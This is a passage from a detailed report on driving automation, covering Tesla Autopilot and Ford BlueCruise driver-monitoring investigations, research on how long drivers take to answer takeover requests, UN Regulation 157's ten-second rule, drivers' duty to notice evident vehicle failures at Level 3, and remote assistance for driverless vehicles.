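NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found it unusual in combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operation. Autopilot resisted drivers' steering corrections, and a successful correction switched off lane centring. Other systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Drivers who lose lane centring with every small correction may well stop making them, though such corrections are one of the few things that keep a Level 2 driver involved. In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have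 switched off lane centring by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot and changed the software. The new software would eventually suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened*. Four months later the regulator, NHTSA, opened a follow-up inquiry. According to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, and part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. When the agency tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That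 result applies only to cars that have to rely on the torque sensor.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated about 99% of the 2.03 million recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The completion rate doesn't show whether the update works, and neither do twenty crashes without the number of miles driven before and after it.

Crashes per mile are hard to compare in any debate about Level 2 safety. Tesla mostly receives automatic data about crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of makers' crash rates. Its investigation is good evidence that drivers fail to watch, but does not establish whether they crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

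### Short glances in a hands-free car

A camera should monitor a driver's attention better than a torque sensor, since it at least registers where the driver is looking. The NTSB could check this after two fatal crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped highways.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane at night. The driver of a car ahead had just swerved round it. The Mach-E's camera had recorded where its driver looked during the last five seconds, in which the car covered about 167 metres:

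| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver had been following directions to a charging station and looked at the road for one second out of five. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices. Each glance at the road restarted Ford's timer, and the system rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The system had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Investigators calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds.

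In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and speeding, so the monitoring was only one factor. The camera system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image showed an object, probably a phone, in the driver's left hand at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone hold a phone in that position in a similar car, the system recorded every look at the phone as a look at the road.

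A system that scores each glance separately will miss a driver who keeps looking away for a second and a half at a time. The investigators could test this weakness directly, and it does not depend on unusual drivers. The two crashes don't show how often this happens, and both cars ran the first version of BlueCruise.

### What better monitoring could change

The Tesla study provides the best argument for driver monitoring, as well as evidence of its weakness. Escalations fell by almost two-thirds in a month, and Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do. But drivers could end the reminders just by nudging the wheel. If they had to look properly at the road to silence a reminder, they might learn just as quickly to watch better. The interruption itself may also help, since Mackworth's telephone calls showed that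 one can restore attention for a time.

The NTSB has asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, already requires cars to detect repeated glances away from the road to earn its top ratings. With the changes the NTSB requested, Ford's system would probably have flagged the driver in San Antonio.

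Cameras that track a driver's gaze would do less for a driver who is looking at the road but expects the car to deal with whatever appears. In the test-track study that ISO cites, the participants who hit the obstacle were looking at the road, so even a camera that tracked their gaze perfectly would have rated them attentive.

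## What happens after a takeover request

A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but has to resume driving when the car asks. Suppose a car is driving itself at 95 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads on a phone, and roadworks have closed a lane ahead. The handover goes roughly like this:

1. The system detects that it is approaching a limit.
2. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving.
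3. The person hears the alert and looks up.
4. They put down the phone and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
5. They work out where the other vehicles are and why the alert came.
6. They choose a response, then steer or brake.
7. They settle back into driving by hand.

The steps overlap, and a person may be holding the wheel before they have seen the closed lane. The car covers about 26 metres every second, so someone who starts steering four seconds after the alert has travelled more than 100 metres by then.

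### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers have timed several points in this sequence, including when the driver's eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. Most report the last of these, the takeover time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define takeover time differently. Some measure until the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

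The choice matters because people take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position whatever the situation. Liang and colleagues suggest that this movement is largely a reflex. A driver facing a complicated junction with cones and merging lorries may therefore grab the wheel as fast as one on an empty road, but with much less idea of what to do next.

The person is not yet driving well when they make their first deliberate input. They still have to deal with whatever caused the alert and get used to steering again, a phase researchers call stabilisation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a study of this phase, cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Other researchers found stabilisation almost impossible in some situations, and recommended that the car stop by itself without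 issuing a takeover request.

In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) says that looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car develop at different rates. In one of Feng's examples, a car nearing unfamiliar roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may only have looked up because the car asked.

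### How long people take

The largest body of evidence is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the alert, or from a critical event if there was no alert, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

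The extremes came from very different tasks. In one of the quickest conditions, participants only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. An average across such tasks gives little guidance for any particular handover, so comparisons within studies, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest constant, are more useful.

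| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having the eyes closed before the alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Having other traffic around* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the alert* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Hearing an alert, compared with only seeing one* | 1.41 seconds faster |
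| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Having a long time budget, compared with a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |

*Five or fewer studies.

The time budget is the time between the alert and the point where the system reaches its limit. People with more time used more of it, so someone who took over slowly may have been able to act faster. They may, for example, have finished a sentence first. Zhang and colleagues therefore called for research that distinguishes between drivers' ability and their motivation to take over.

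The gain from practice makes these results harder to apply to real cars. A volunteer may take over several times in an afternoon, but the owner of a reliable Level 3 car may go months without an unexpected takeover request. The first attempt in an experiment is probably a better guide to how that owner would respond, and it was one second slower than the next attempt.

The figures also describe groups, not individuals. Martens and Zhang (2020), presenting the results later in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that some people could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that crashes come from such outliers. They added that the analysis had measured how long takeovers took, not how well people performed them.

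### The slowest drivers

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. The study asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system until the car prompted them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car would travel about 59 metres in the shorter time and 804 metres in the longer one. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

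Some of the slow drivers may have seen no need to rush. But planned handovers, such as those before a motorway exit, could be common, and designers who copied their timing from emergency experiments would make them needlessly abrupt. Eriksson warned that a seven-second lead time could cause swerving or harsh braking, which is acceptable when avoiding a crash but hazardous when nothing is wrong.

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most people cluster around fairly short times and a few take far longer. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. For older drivers the average was 4.33 seconds and the standard deviation 1.84. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data:

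| Group | Average | 1 in 20 takes longer than | 1 in 100 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers | 3.6 s | 7.0 s | 9.6 s |
| Older drivers | 4.3 s | 7.8 s | 10.3 s |

If drivers had seven seconds to respond, well above the averages, one younger driver in 20 would still not have begun to steer or brake when the time ran out. Age may matter less than this comparison suggests, since another experiment in the same review found no significant difference between young and old drivers.

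### Phones, drowsiness and real roads

Talking on a phone seems to delay a takeover less than holding one. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, a phone conversation added only 0.18 seconds to young drivers' takeover time in light traffic. For those not on the phone, heavy traffic added 0.94 seconds compared with light traffic. A driver holding a device has to put it down before steering, which may explain much of the 1.33-second delay in the meta-analysis.

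Drowsiness is harder to assess. The 2019 meta-analysis could not include it as a factor because many studies had not recorded it. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness from fatigue, because long monotony can exhaust a driver's attention without making them sleepy. But sustained fatigue can turn into drowsiness, and either can leave a driver less able to work out what is happening on the road.

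The usual experiment is also too short to make anyone sleepy. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task, and the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Eriksson and Stanton's requests came after 30 to 45 seconds. A commuter could spend an hour in an automated car with nothing to do. The car might keep its user awake by talking to them. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy people felt, but the study did not establish whether they would also take over better.

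Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. A separate dataset covers 1,143 takeovers on real roads, reported by four manufacturers whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The people in those cars were probably test drivers already watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a private owner reading a book would take over.

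On real roads, drivers using Level 2 systems also often take over without any alert, which leaves no request to measure their responses from. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of everyday driving, instead measures responses from the moment the system logged that it had switched off.

An alert can also come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests in which researchers drove two real cars into situations where lane keeping failed. One car alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Only a driver who was already watching could have corrected the car's path in that time. Experimenters choose the time budget in a simulator, but on the road it depends on how early the car detects the problem.

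### How much warning is enough

Researchers most often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they test different situations and judge success differently, one by counting collisions and another by asking how comfortable people felt. In one study, older participants preferred 45 seconds over 15.

The review treats the time budget as a sum:

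*time budget = takeover time + buffer*

The buffer is the time left for the person to finish the manoeuvre after their first deliberate input. Across the studies that gave enough information, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, for a total of a little under nine seconds. In another experiment that compared buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit. These figures are rough because the experiments differed, but they suggest that a time budget equal to the takeover time would be far too short.

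More time is not always better, because people may take an alert for a false alarm and ignore it if it comes long before anything visible happens. Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long each user will need and adds a buffer. If a camera shows that the user is holding a phone, for example, the car would issue the alert earlier. This works well for a motorway exit whose position is known in advance. It helps much less with a load that has just fallen off a lorry, because the car cannot alert a slow person any earlier.

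### Ten seconds as a design specification

J3016 requires only sufficient time, but the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), are more specific. The regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request. It covers systems that drive on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The current version allows speeds up to 130 km/h, compared with 60 km/h in the original.

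If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a stop. In those ten seconds, a car travels 264 metres at 95 km/h or 333 metres at 120 km/h. It then needs more room to stop. The stopping distances in the table are based on steady braking at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to brake to a stop | Total |
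|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 120 km/h | 333 m | 139 m | 472 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The totals use unrounded distances. Doubling the speed doubles the first distance and quadruples the second. On the same assumptions, a car that could recognise an obstacle 250 metres ahead could give the driver the full ten seconds and still stop in time only at speeds up to 72 km/h.

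Carmakers can work around this in some ways. The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as reaching the motorway exit where the trip leaves the permitted roads, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Designers can choose any distance for the alert before a planned event. For an unplanned one, the car may have to slow down while it waits, which gives the driver more time. The United Nations also limits the maximum speed according to what the sensors can detect under current conditions, and the stated detection range must allow for wear over the vehicle's life.

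When there is no time to hand over to the driver, the car has to act alone. A car travelling at 120 km/h with a stationary object 150 metres ahead in its lane has 4.5 seconds before impact, but can still stop by braking at 3.7 m/s². At 100 metres, it would have to brake at about 5.6 m/s². The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² would not avoid the crash, and provides for the system to make an emergency manoeuvre in such cases.

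Other requirements make it easier for the driver to take over. The system must operate the wipers, lights and demister so the driver can see when they take over. Built-in screens showing a film or a game must switch off as soon as the transition demand starts. This removes one distraction and acts as an extra alert, but it doesn't address handheld phones, which the meta-analysis links to one of the longest delays.

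### When nobody responds

If the user does not respond to a takeover request, perhaps because they are asleep, ill or wearing headphones, Regulation 157 requires the car to perform its minimum risk manoeuvre. Depending on the car and the road, it may stop on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 car stops in its lane and switches on its hazard lights when its user does not respond after a traffic jam clears.

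A car that can stop safely by itself in some cases but relies on a person in others is not Level 4. Suppose a car can reach a safe stop by itself on 98% of its permitted roads and needs the user on the remaining 2%. The user, who could sleep in a Level 4 car, has to stay receptive for the whole journey because they cannot know when the car will need them.

An in-lane stop is much less safe on a fast road than in a jam. If a driver approaching the stopped car from behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, they need about 22 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 159 metres from 120 km/h.

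### Two duties in one car

In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features, the driver can switch between these duties during one trip. The features may feel almost identical to the driver, since both hold the lane and keep a gap to the car ahead, but only the Level 2 feature requires the driver to watch the road.

Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is more dangerous than the reverse. A person who makes this mistake will read while nobody is watching for a stationary lorry, and may wait for a takeover request that a Level 2 system is not required to issue. A person who mistakes Level 3 for Level 2 will just watch the road unnecessarily.

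The switch can go wrong. When a traffic-jam system reaches its speed limit and the car then offers a Level 2 motorway feature, the user may put their hands on the wheel, feel the car still steering, and go back to their phone. Habits from Level 2 could make this worse. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study learned within a month to silence a reminder by nudging the wheel, and someone with that habit might answer a takeover request the same way, which would show that they were awake but not yet driving.

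Clear displays, distinct sounds and training should help. The FIA points out that a vehicle's ability to drive itself does not ensure that an everyday driver knows how to operate it safely, and says its member clubs will teach drivers about these systems. It also wants regulators to ensure that responsibility does not pass to the user while the system is driving. On a trip that alternates between levels, this depends on a reliable record of which feature was on at each moment.

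### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, argues that a car meeting only the minimum for Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. J3016 requires only a few seconds' warning of a fault in the automation, and some faults in the vehicle may come with no warning. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he also considers ten seconds too short for complex situations at higher speeds. At the time, the UN rules still applied only up to 60 km/h.

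Koopman sees two ways to make Level 3 acceptable. One is to monitor users well enough to ensure they can always respond, which is harder than at Level 2 because users have even less to do at Level 3. The other is to use Level 3 only where an in-lane stop is safe enough, and have the car detect every relevant fault and at least stop. If engineers can go further and guarantee a safe stop whatever goes wrong, he says, they could just build a Level 4 system.

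One reply is that carmakers who skip Level 3 may spend years selling Level 2 instead. As the previous section described, people are bad at watching a reliable car, and looking up when a loud alert sounds is much easier than noticing a rare hazard unprompted. Level 3 also moves the duty to detect hazards onto the manufacturer, which can test for them. In a slow traffic jam, the consequences of a missed alert are fairly mild.

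Level 4 is not a simple alternative either. A Level 4 car can manage its own fallback, but the definition does not specify how often it will need to. According to Koopman, a car that pulled over every kilometre and waited for someone to drive it back onto the road could count as Level 4. A driver who is asleep when the car stops in a breakdown lane is also not especially safe.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than whether to build Level 3 at all. Koopman's second route is close to what Regulation 157 originally allowed, a system for slow traffic that stops if nobody responds. His objections are stronger at higher speeds, because the person has more to take in and a stopped car is in more danger. A Level 3 system for 120 km/h would need very good sensors and a reliable way to leave the carriageway, and a maker that had built these would have done much of the work for Level 4. The takeover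 studies support this view, since a small share of users will probably miss any deadline short enough to be practical.

### Level 3 in late 2026

Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes* (4 December 2026) reports that Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from the new S-Class. Drive Pilot had most recently reached 95 km/h. A carmaker may drop a feature because of cost or weak demand, so the withdrawal does not show that the handover was unsafe.

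China is moving the other way, but cautiously. It granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the carmaker BYD announced a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). The permit covers only BYD's own test cars. The company says it has built tenfold redundancy into the system's sensing, computing and control, but Matta notes there is no independent evidence of this yet.

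A BYD executive said in October that Level 3 could reach customers in 2028, with higher levels perhaps one or two years later. If that forecast holds, Level 3 would be BYD's highest level for only a short time. But forecasts in this field have often been too optimistic, and a delay to Level 4 would leave drivers responsible for answering takeover requests for longer.

The rules are also changing. UN drafters were still amending the fallback requirements in Regulation No. 185, the new regulation for automated driving systems, between April and June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. China has issued a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads, and Level 3 cars to monitor whether their drivers are ready to take over, according to China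 Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). J3016 makes such monitoring optional.

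## Failures the person must notice without an alert

A Level 3 car can issue a takeover request only for a problem it has detected. A tyre can burst or a suspension part can break without setting off an alert, so the fallback-ready user must also respond to evident failures, which are faults that a receptive person would notice unprompted.

### A burst tyre and a missing mirror

SAE International explains this duty mainly through examples. In one, a Level 3 car is driving itself in stop-and-go traffic when its left front tyre blows out. The person in the driver's seat feels the car pull sharply to the left, takes over and steers onto the shoulder. They could feel the pull without looking up, even if they had been reading.

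The duty also covers a broken suspension or body part, even if the car gives no alert. SAE International does not describe how such a break would feel, but a wheel that has lost its support would probably make the car lurch, sag or knock loudly.

By contrast, SAE International does not expect even a receptive person to notice if the glass falls out of the left door mirror on a free-flowing motorway, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving.

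These cases suggest that the duty covers a fault only if it produces a strong cue, it affects the driving, and the person would notice it without checking. The mirror meets none of these conditions, so it is clearly outside the duty. The duty also excludes an obvious rattle from a roof box, which does not affect the driving, and a slow leak of brake fluid, which is dangerous but gives little sign at first, because the definition of the fallback-ready user covers only failures that are both evident and relevant to the driving task.

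A failure counts as relevant only if it affects the system's driving. The system may not use the door mirrors, but the person will want them as soon as they take over. Someone who answers a takeover request and checks the left mirror before changing lanes may discover only then that its glass is missing.

### Why the system does not have this job

SAE International does not require a Level 3 system to monitor the vehicle's condition. The system may therefore keep steering a car with a broken suspension part, and the person who feels the car sag may be the only one able to react.

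This is why a Level 3 system must hand over control immediately when the person asks. The drawback is that a startled person can also take the wheel from a system that was handling the situation.

The arrangement depends on distinguishing the driving system, whose failures must trigger an alert, from the rest of the car, whose failures need not. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2022, pointed out that this distinction is hard to make. Smith asked whether a brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes on command, belongs to the driving system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. At Level 3, the answer could determine whether the manufacturer must provide an alert or the person has to feel the fault.

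Two of Smith's other examples are easier to classify. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the driving system has failed, and a Level 3 car should issue a takeover request. If the driveshaft breaks, the vehicle has failed, and the person may have to work that out from the noise and loss of power.

### Announced, evident and silent failures

A failure is announced if it comes with an alert, evident if it comes with a strong physical cue, and silent if it comes with neither.

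| Failure | Example | Who must notice at Level 2 | Who must notice at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A radar sensor fails and the car sounds an alert | Driver | System, which then alerts the person |
| Evident | A tyre blows out | Driver | Fallback-ready user |
| Silent | The system misses an obstacle | Driver | System |

The last row shows the biggest difference between the two levels. Suppose the car's software classifies a dark mattress in the lane as a shadow. The car drives smoothly, without braking or sounding an alert, until it hits the mattress. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for seeing the mattress and braking. Only the system has that responsibility at Level 3, so a person who was reading has not neglected any duty, even though they could have prevented the crash if they had happened to look up.

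On a strict reading of J3016, nobody has to notice a hidden vehicle fault at Level 3, such as a slow brake-fluid leak, because the system need not monitor the vehicle and the person need respond only to evident failures. A manufacturer can close such gaps by adding sensors. A tyre-pressure sensor, for example, can alert the person to a slow puncture.

A silent failure can also become evident as it gets worse. A soft tyre may have no noticeable effect for an hour and then start to pull the car to one side. The pull has no natural threshold at which it becomes evident, and J3016 does not define one.

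### Silent failures in the simulator

Several research teams have made automated cars fail without warning to see how people respond. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, asked 20 people to supervise a simulated car on tight bends at about 18 mph. Partway through every trial, the car began to steer slightly wrong and drift towards the edge of the road, though in some trials the error was negligible. The failure had 28 versions. If nobody acted, the car would have left its lane in 2.2 seconds in the most abrupt version and almost 20 seconds in the gentlest.

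People noticed gentle failures later than abrupt ones, but still had more time left when they took over. The fitted line for people with no other task was roughly:

*time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available*

The average person took over after about 1.1 seconds when 2.2 seconds were available, and after about 5.8 seconds when 9.6 were available. People therefore take over later when a gentle drift gives them a weaker cue, though such a drift also leaves them more time.

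Drivers left the road in only nine trials, about 0.25% of the total. But Mole and colleagues regard their results as a best case, because the participants were watching an empty road and had already seen many failures. People are about a second slower on their first takeover than on their second. When the researchers added this delay to their model, they predicted that more than 75% of failures on two typical British bends, one on a rural road and one on a motorway, would end with the car out of its lane. However, the simulator lacked motion and vehicle sounds, both of which could have helped participants notice failures sooner.

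Trial-to-trial variation in the same person's reactions accounted for about 61% of the spread in the model's predictions, compared with 35% for differences between people. Choosing only quick drivers would therefore leave most of the spread.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested something closer to the Level 3 duty, although they described their system as Level 2. They told 30 drivers that the automation would fail without warning but that they did not need to look out for failures. The simulated car travelled at 70 mph. At each failure, the steering wheel shifted by just 0.2 degrees and the dashboard display changed without a sound. In one drive, the drivers read out words on roadside signs, and in the other they also did a visual task on a touchscreen.

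The drivers noticed all 360 failures. They took about 1.5 seconds on average to react when they only had to read the signs and about 2.2 seconds when they had the touchscreen task. The car strayed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them during the touchscreen drive. Drivers reacted faster on bends than on straights, probably because they could see the car failing to follow the curve, but they also left their lane more often on bends.

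These results may overstate how well people catch faint failures without looking for them. The participants knew that failures were coming, and they reacted faster to the third than to the first. They also kept looking back at the road for the sign-reading task. During the touchscreen drive, about a third of their fixations in the ten seconds before a failure were on the road ahead. An owner absorbed in a film might look up much less.

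### Silent failures compared with alerted ones

*Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) compared silent and alerted failures. In a simulator, 64 people supervised a Level 2 car in a three-vehicle convoy at 65 mph. In some drives the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stalled vehicle, and in others it braked unexpectedly. Half of the participants got a takeover request with sound and a visual signal, and the other half got no alert.

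In every scenario, the median driver took longer to respond without an alert, but the differences were not statistically significant. The urgency of the situation mattered more. The researchers had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive, and an alert adds little for someone who is already looking at the stalled car, so the result does not show that alerts are useless. The analysis also excluded 11 of the 256 drives because they ended in crashes, so the response times leave out some of the worst outcomes. McDonald and colleagues call their findings a "best case scenario" for silent failures.

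People who were not watching did far worse in a test-track study by the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden, reported in DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024). The 49 participants believed they were in a Level 3 car, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering with a joystick from behind a partition. Participants read, answered emails or did something else of their choice.

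Each participant first received a takeover request, either with a sensor-fault message or for no apparent reason. Some minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without an alert. Nobody took over safely in time. Six took over a little late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 took over too late or did nothing. After a clear takeover request, people had their hands on the wheel in 5.1 seconds on average, although four did not try to take over.

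| Study | What people were doing | Response to silent failures | Response to alerted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | Supervising | About 1.1 s for the most abrupt failure, longer for gentler ones | Not tested |
| Louw and colleagues | Reading road signs, with or without a touchscreen task | All noticed; about 2.2 s with the task, 1.5 s without | Not tested |
| McDonald and colleagues | Supervising with hands on the wheel | Slower median than with an alert | No significant difference in time |
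| DEKRA | Reading, emailing or similar | None in time, 6 slightly late, 40 too late or never | Hands on wheel after 5.1 s on average |

The test-track comparison is imperfect because the alert always came before the drift, and because putting both hands on the wheel is easier than recovering a car that is crossing into another lane. But those differences alone probably don't explain such a large gap. The gap suggests that a person who has stopped watching is a very weak defence against silent failures, and it supports making the system responsible for catching them at Level 3.

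None of the four experiments included a blow-out or a broken suspension part. A slow drift gives no strong cue, so the people who missed it on the test track did not fail their Level 3 duty. The experiments therefore show much more about silent failures than about the evident ones a person is supposed to catch.

### Does the duty bring monitoring back?

In a joint 2022 report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales objected that people cannot stop watching if they remain responsible for anything that comes without an alert. They thought SAE's blow-out example expected too much. Even fully engaged drivers often fail to handle a burst tyre, and many panic and brake hard. The commissions feared that a person looking up from another activity would do worse, and thought the system was better placed to respond.

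They cited 612 deaths in US incidents involving tyre blow-outs in 2019. That figure cannot show how often drivers fail to handle a blow-out, because it does not include the blow-outs they handled safely.

Some countries have gone further than SAE. German law lets the person turn away from the road but requires them to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. When the upper house of parliament considered the law, important road signs and bad weather came up as possible examples. French law expects the user to respond to traffic officers and emergency vehicles. Australia's National Transport Commission has recommended a duty to stay vigilant for emergency vehicles and mechanical failure.

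The objection is very strong against a duty to notice road signs, since someone reading a book will not see them. The Scottish Law Commission and its partner warned that lawmakers might base lists of what the person must notice on what the system cannot do rather than on what an inattentive person can do. They recommended that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the person responds only to clear and timely alerts. They noted that this is stricter than SAE Level 3, which also relies on the person to notice evident vehicle failures.

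The duty SAE International defines is much narrower than the German or French one. It covers faults in the vehicle, not signs, weather or ambulances, which a Level 3 system must detect itself. SAE also distinguishes noticing from monitoring. For example, a person can notice that a trailer hitch has fallen off without having monitored it.

This reply works for a violent pull to one side, which can interrupt someone who is reading. It is less convincing for a failing suspension part that at first only knocks faintly, because noticing it might require the person to keep comparing the ride with how the car normally feels, which is a form of monitoring. The duty is therefore reasonable only if "evident" means a cue strong enough to interrupt whatever the person is permitted to do.

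The reply also does not address the commissions' other concern. A person may notice a blow-out at once and still not know what is in the next lane. Unlike someone answering a planned takeover request, they have no time to prepare, and the car is already pulling to one side. A system that can hold the car straight after a blow-out and then alert the person would be safer than one that relies on the person to notice the blow-out and keep the car straight.

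People may also start monitoring again after seeing the car fail, whatever their formal duty is. In the DEKRA study, participants spent about 35% of their time watching the road and the controls when the car drove without problems. This rose to about 44% after a takeover request and 54% after the silent drift.

### Reading, headphones and sleep

Whether a person notices a failure depends on the fault and on which of their senses are free. A driver who is reading misses most visual cues, such as smoke from the bonnet, but can still hear and feel the car. They should still notice a burst tyre, but would probably miss a silent change on the dashboard.

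Someone wearing headphones may miss a bang or a knocking wheel but can still feel the car pull. Sirens are a bigger problem for laws like the French one, because people who are hard of hearing or playing loud music may not hear them. Listening can also take up attention without blocking any cue. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, a task that involved listening for target letters slowed responses to silent failures by about 0.2 seconds on average.

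A manufacturer that lets people wear headphones and watch films reduces the number of faults they can be relied on to notice. It could compensate with more sensors, or with alerts that shake the seat.

Under J3016, a blow-out is not a silent failure even if the person is asleep and misses nearly every cue, because the test is what a receptive person would notice. Someone who falls asleep has neglected their duty, even if the jolt wakes them and they grab the wheel.

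## Remote staff who answer driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to supervise it or answer a takeover request. When its software has low confidence in what to do, it can send a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. That person's duty resembles receptivity, since they respond to requests instead of watching the road. But they take requests from a whole fleet, so even an alert person can reply late because other cars are ahead in the queue.

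### Assisting, driving and standing by

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still does all the driving, including any fallback. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go ahead. An assistant can also supply a new path around roadworks.

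A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can override the automated system. SAE does not count remote driving as driving automation. In its example, a delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the side of a campus road, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard.

A remote fallback-ready user answers a Level 3 vehicle's takeover requests from a distance, and becomes a remote driver on taking over.

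An assistant who has to identify a bag needs a clear picture, but a short delay does little harm because the vehicle has stopped. A remote driver needs a continuous live view of the road, and even a small delay matters. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on the US industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time.

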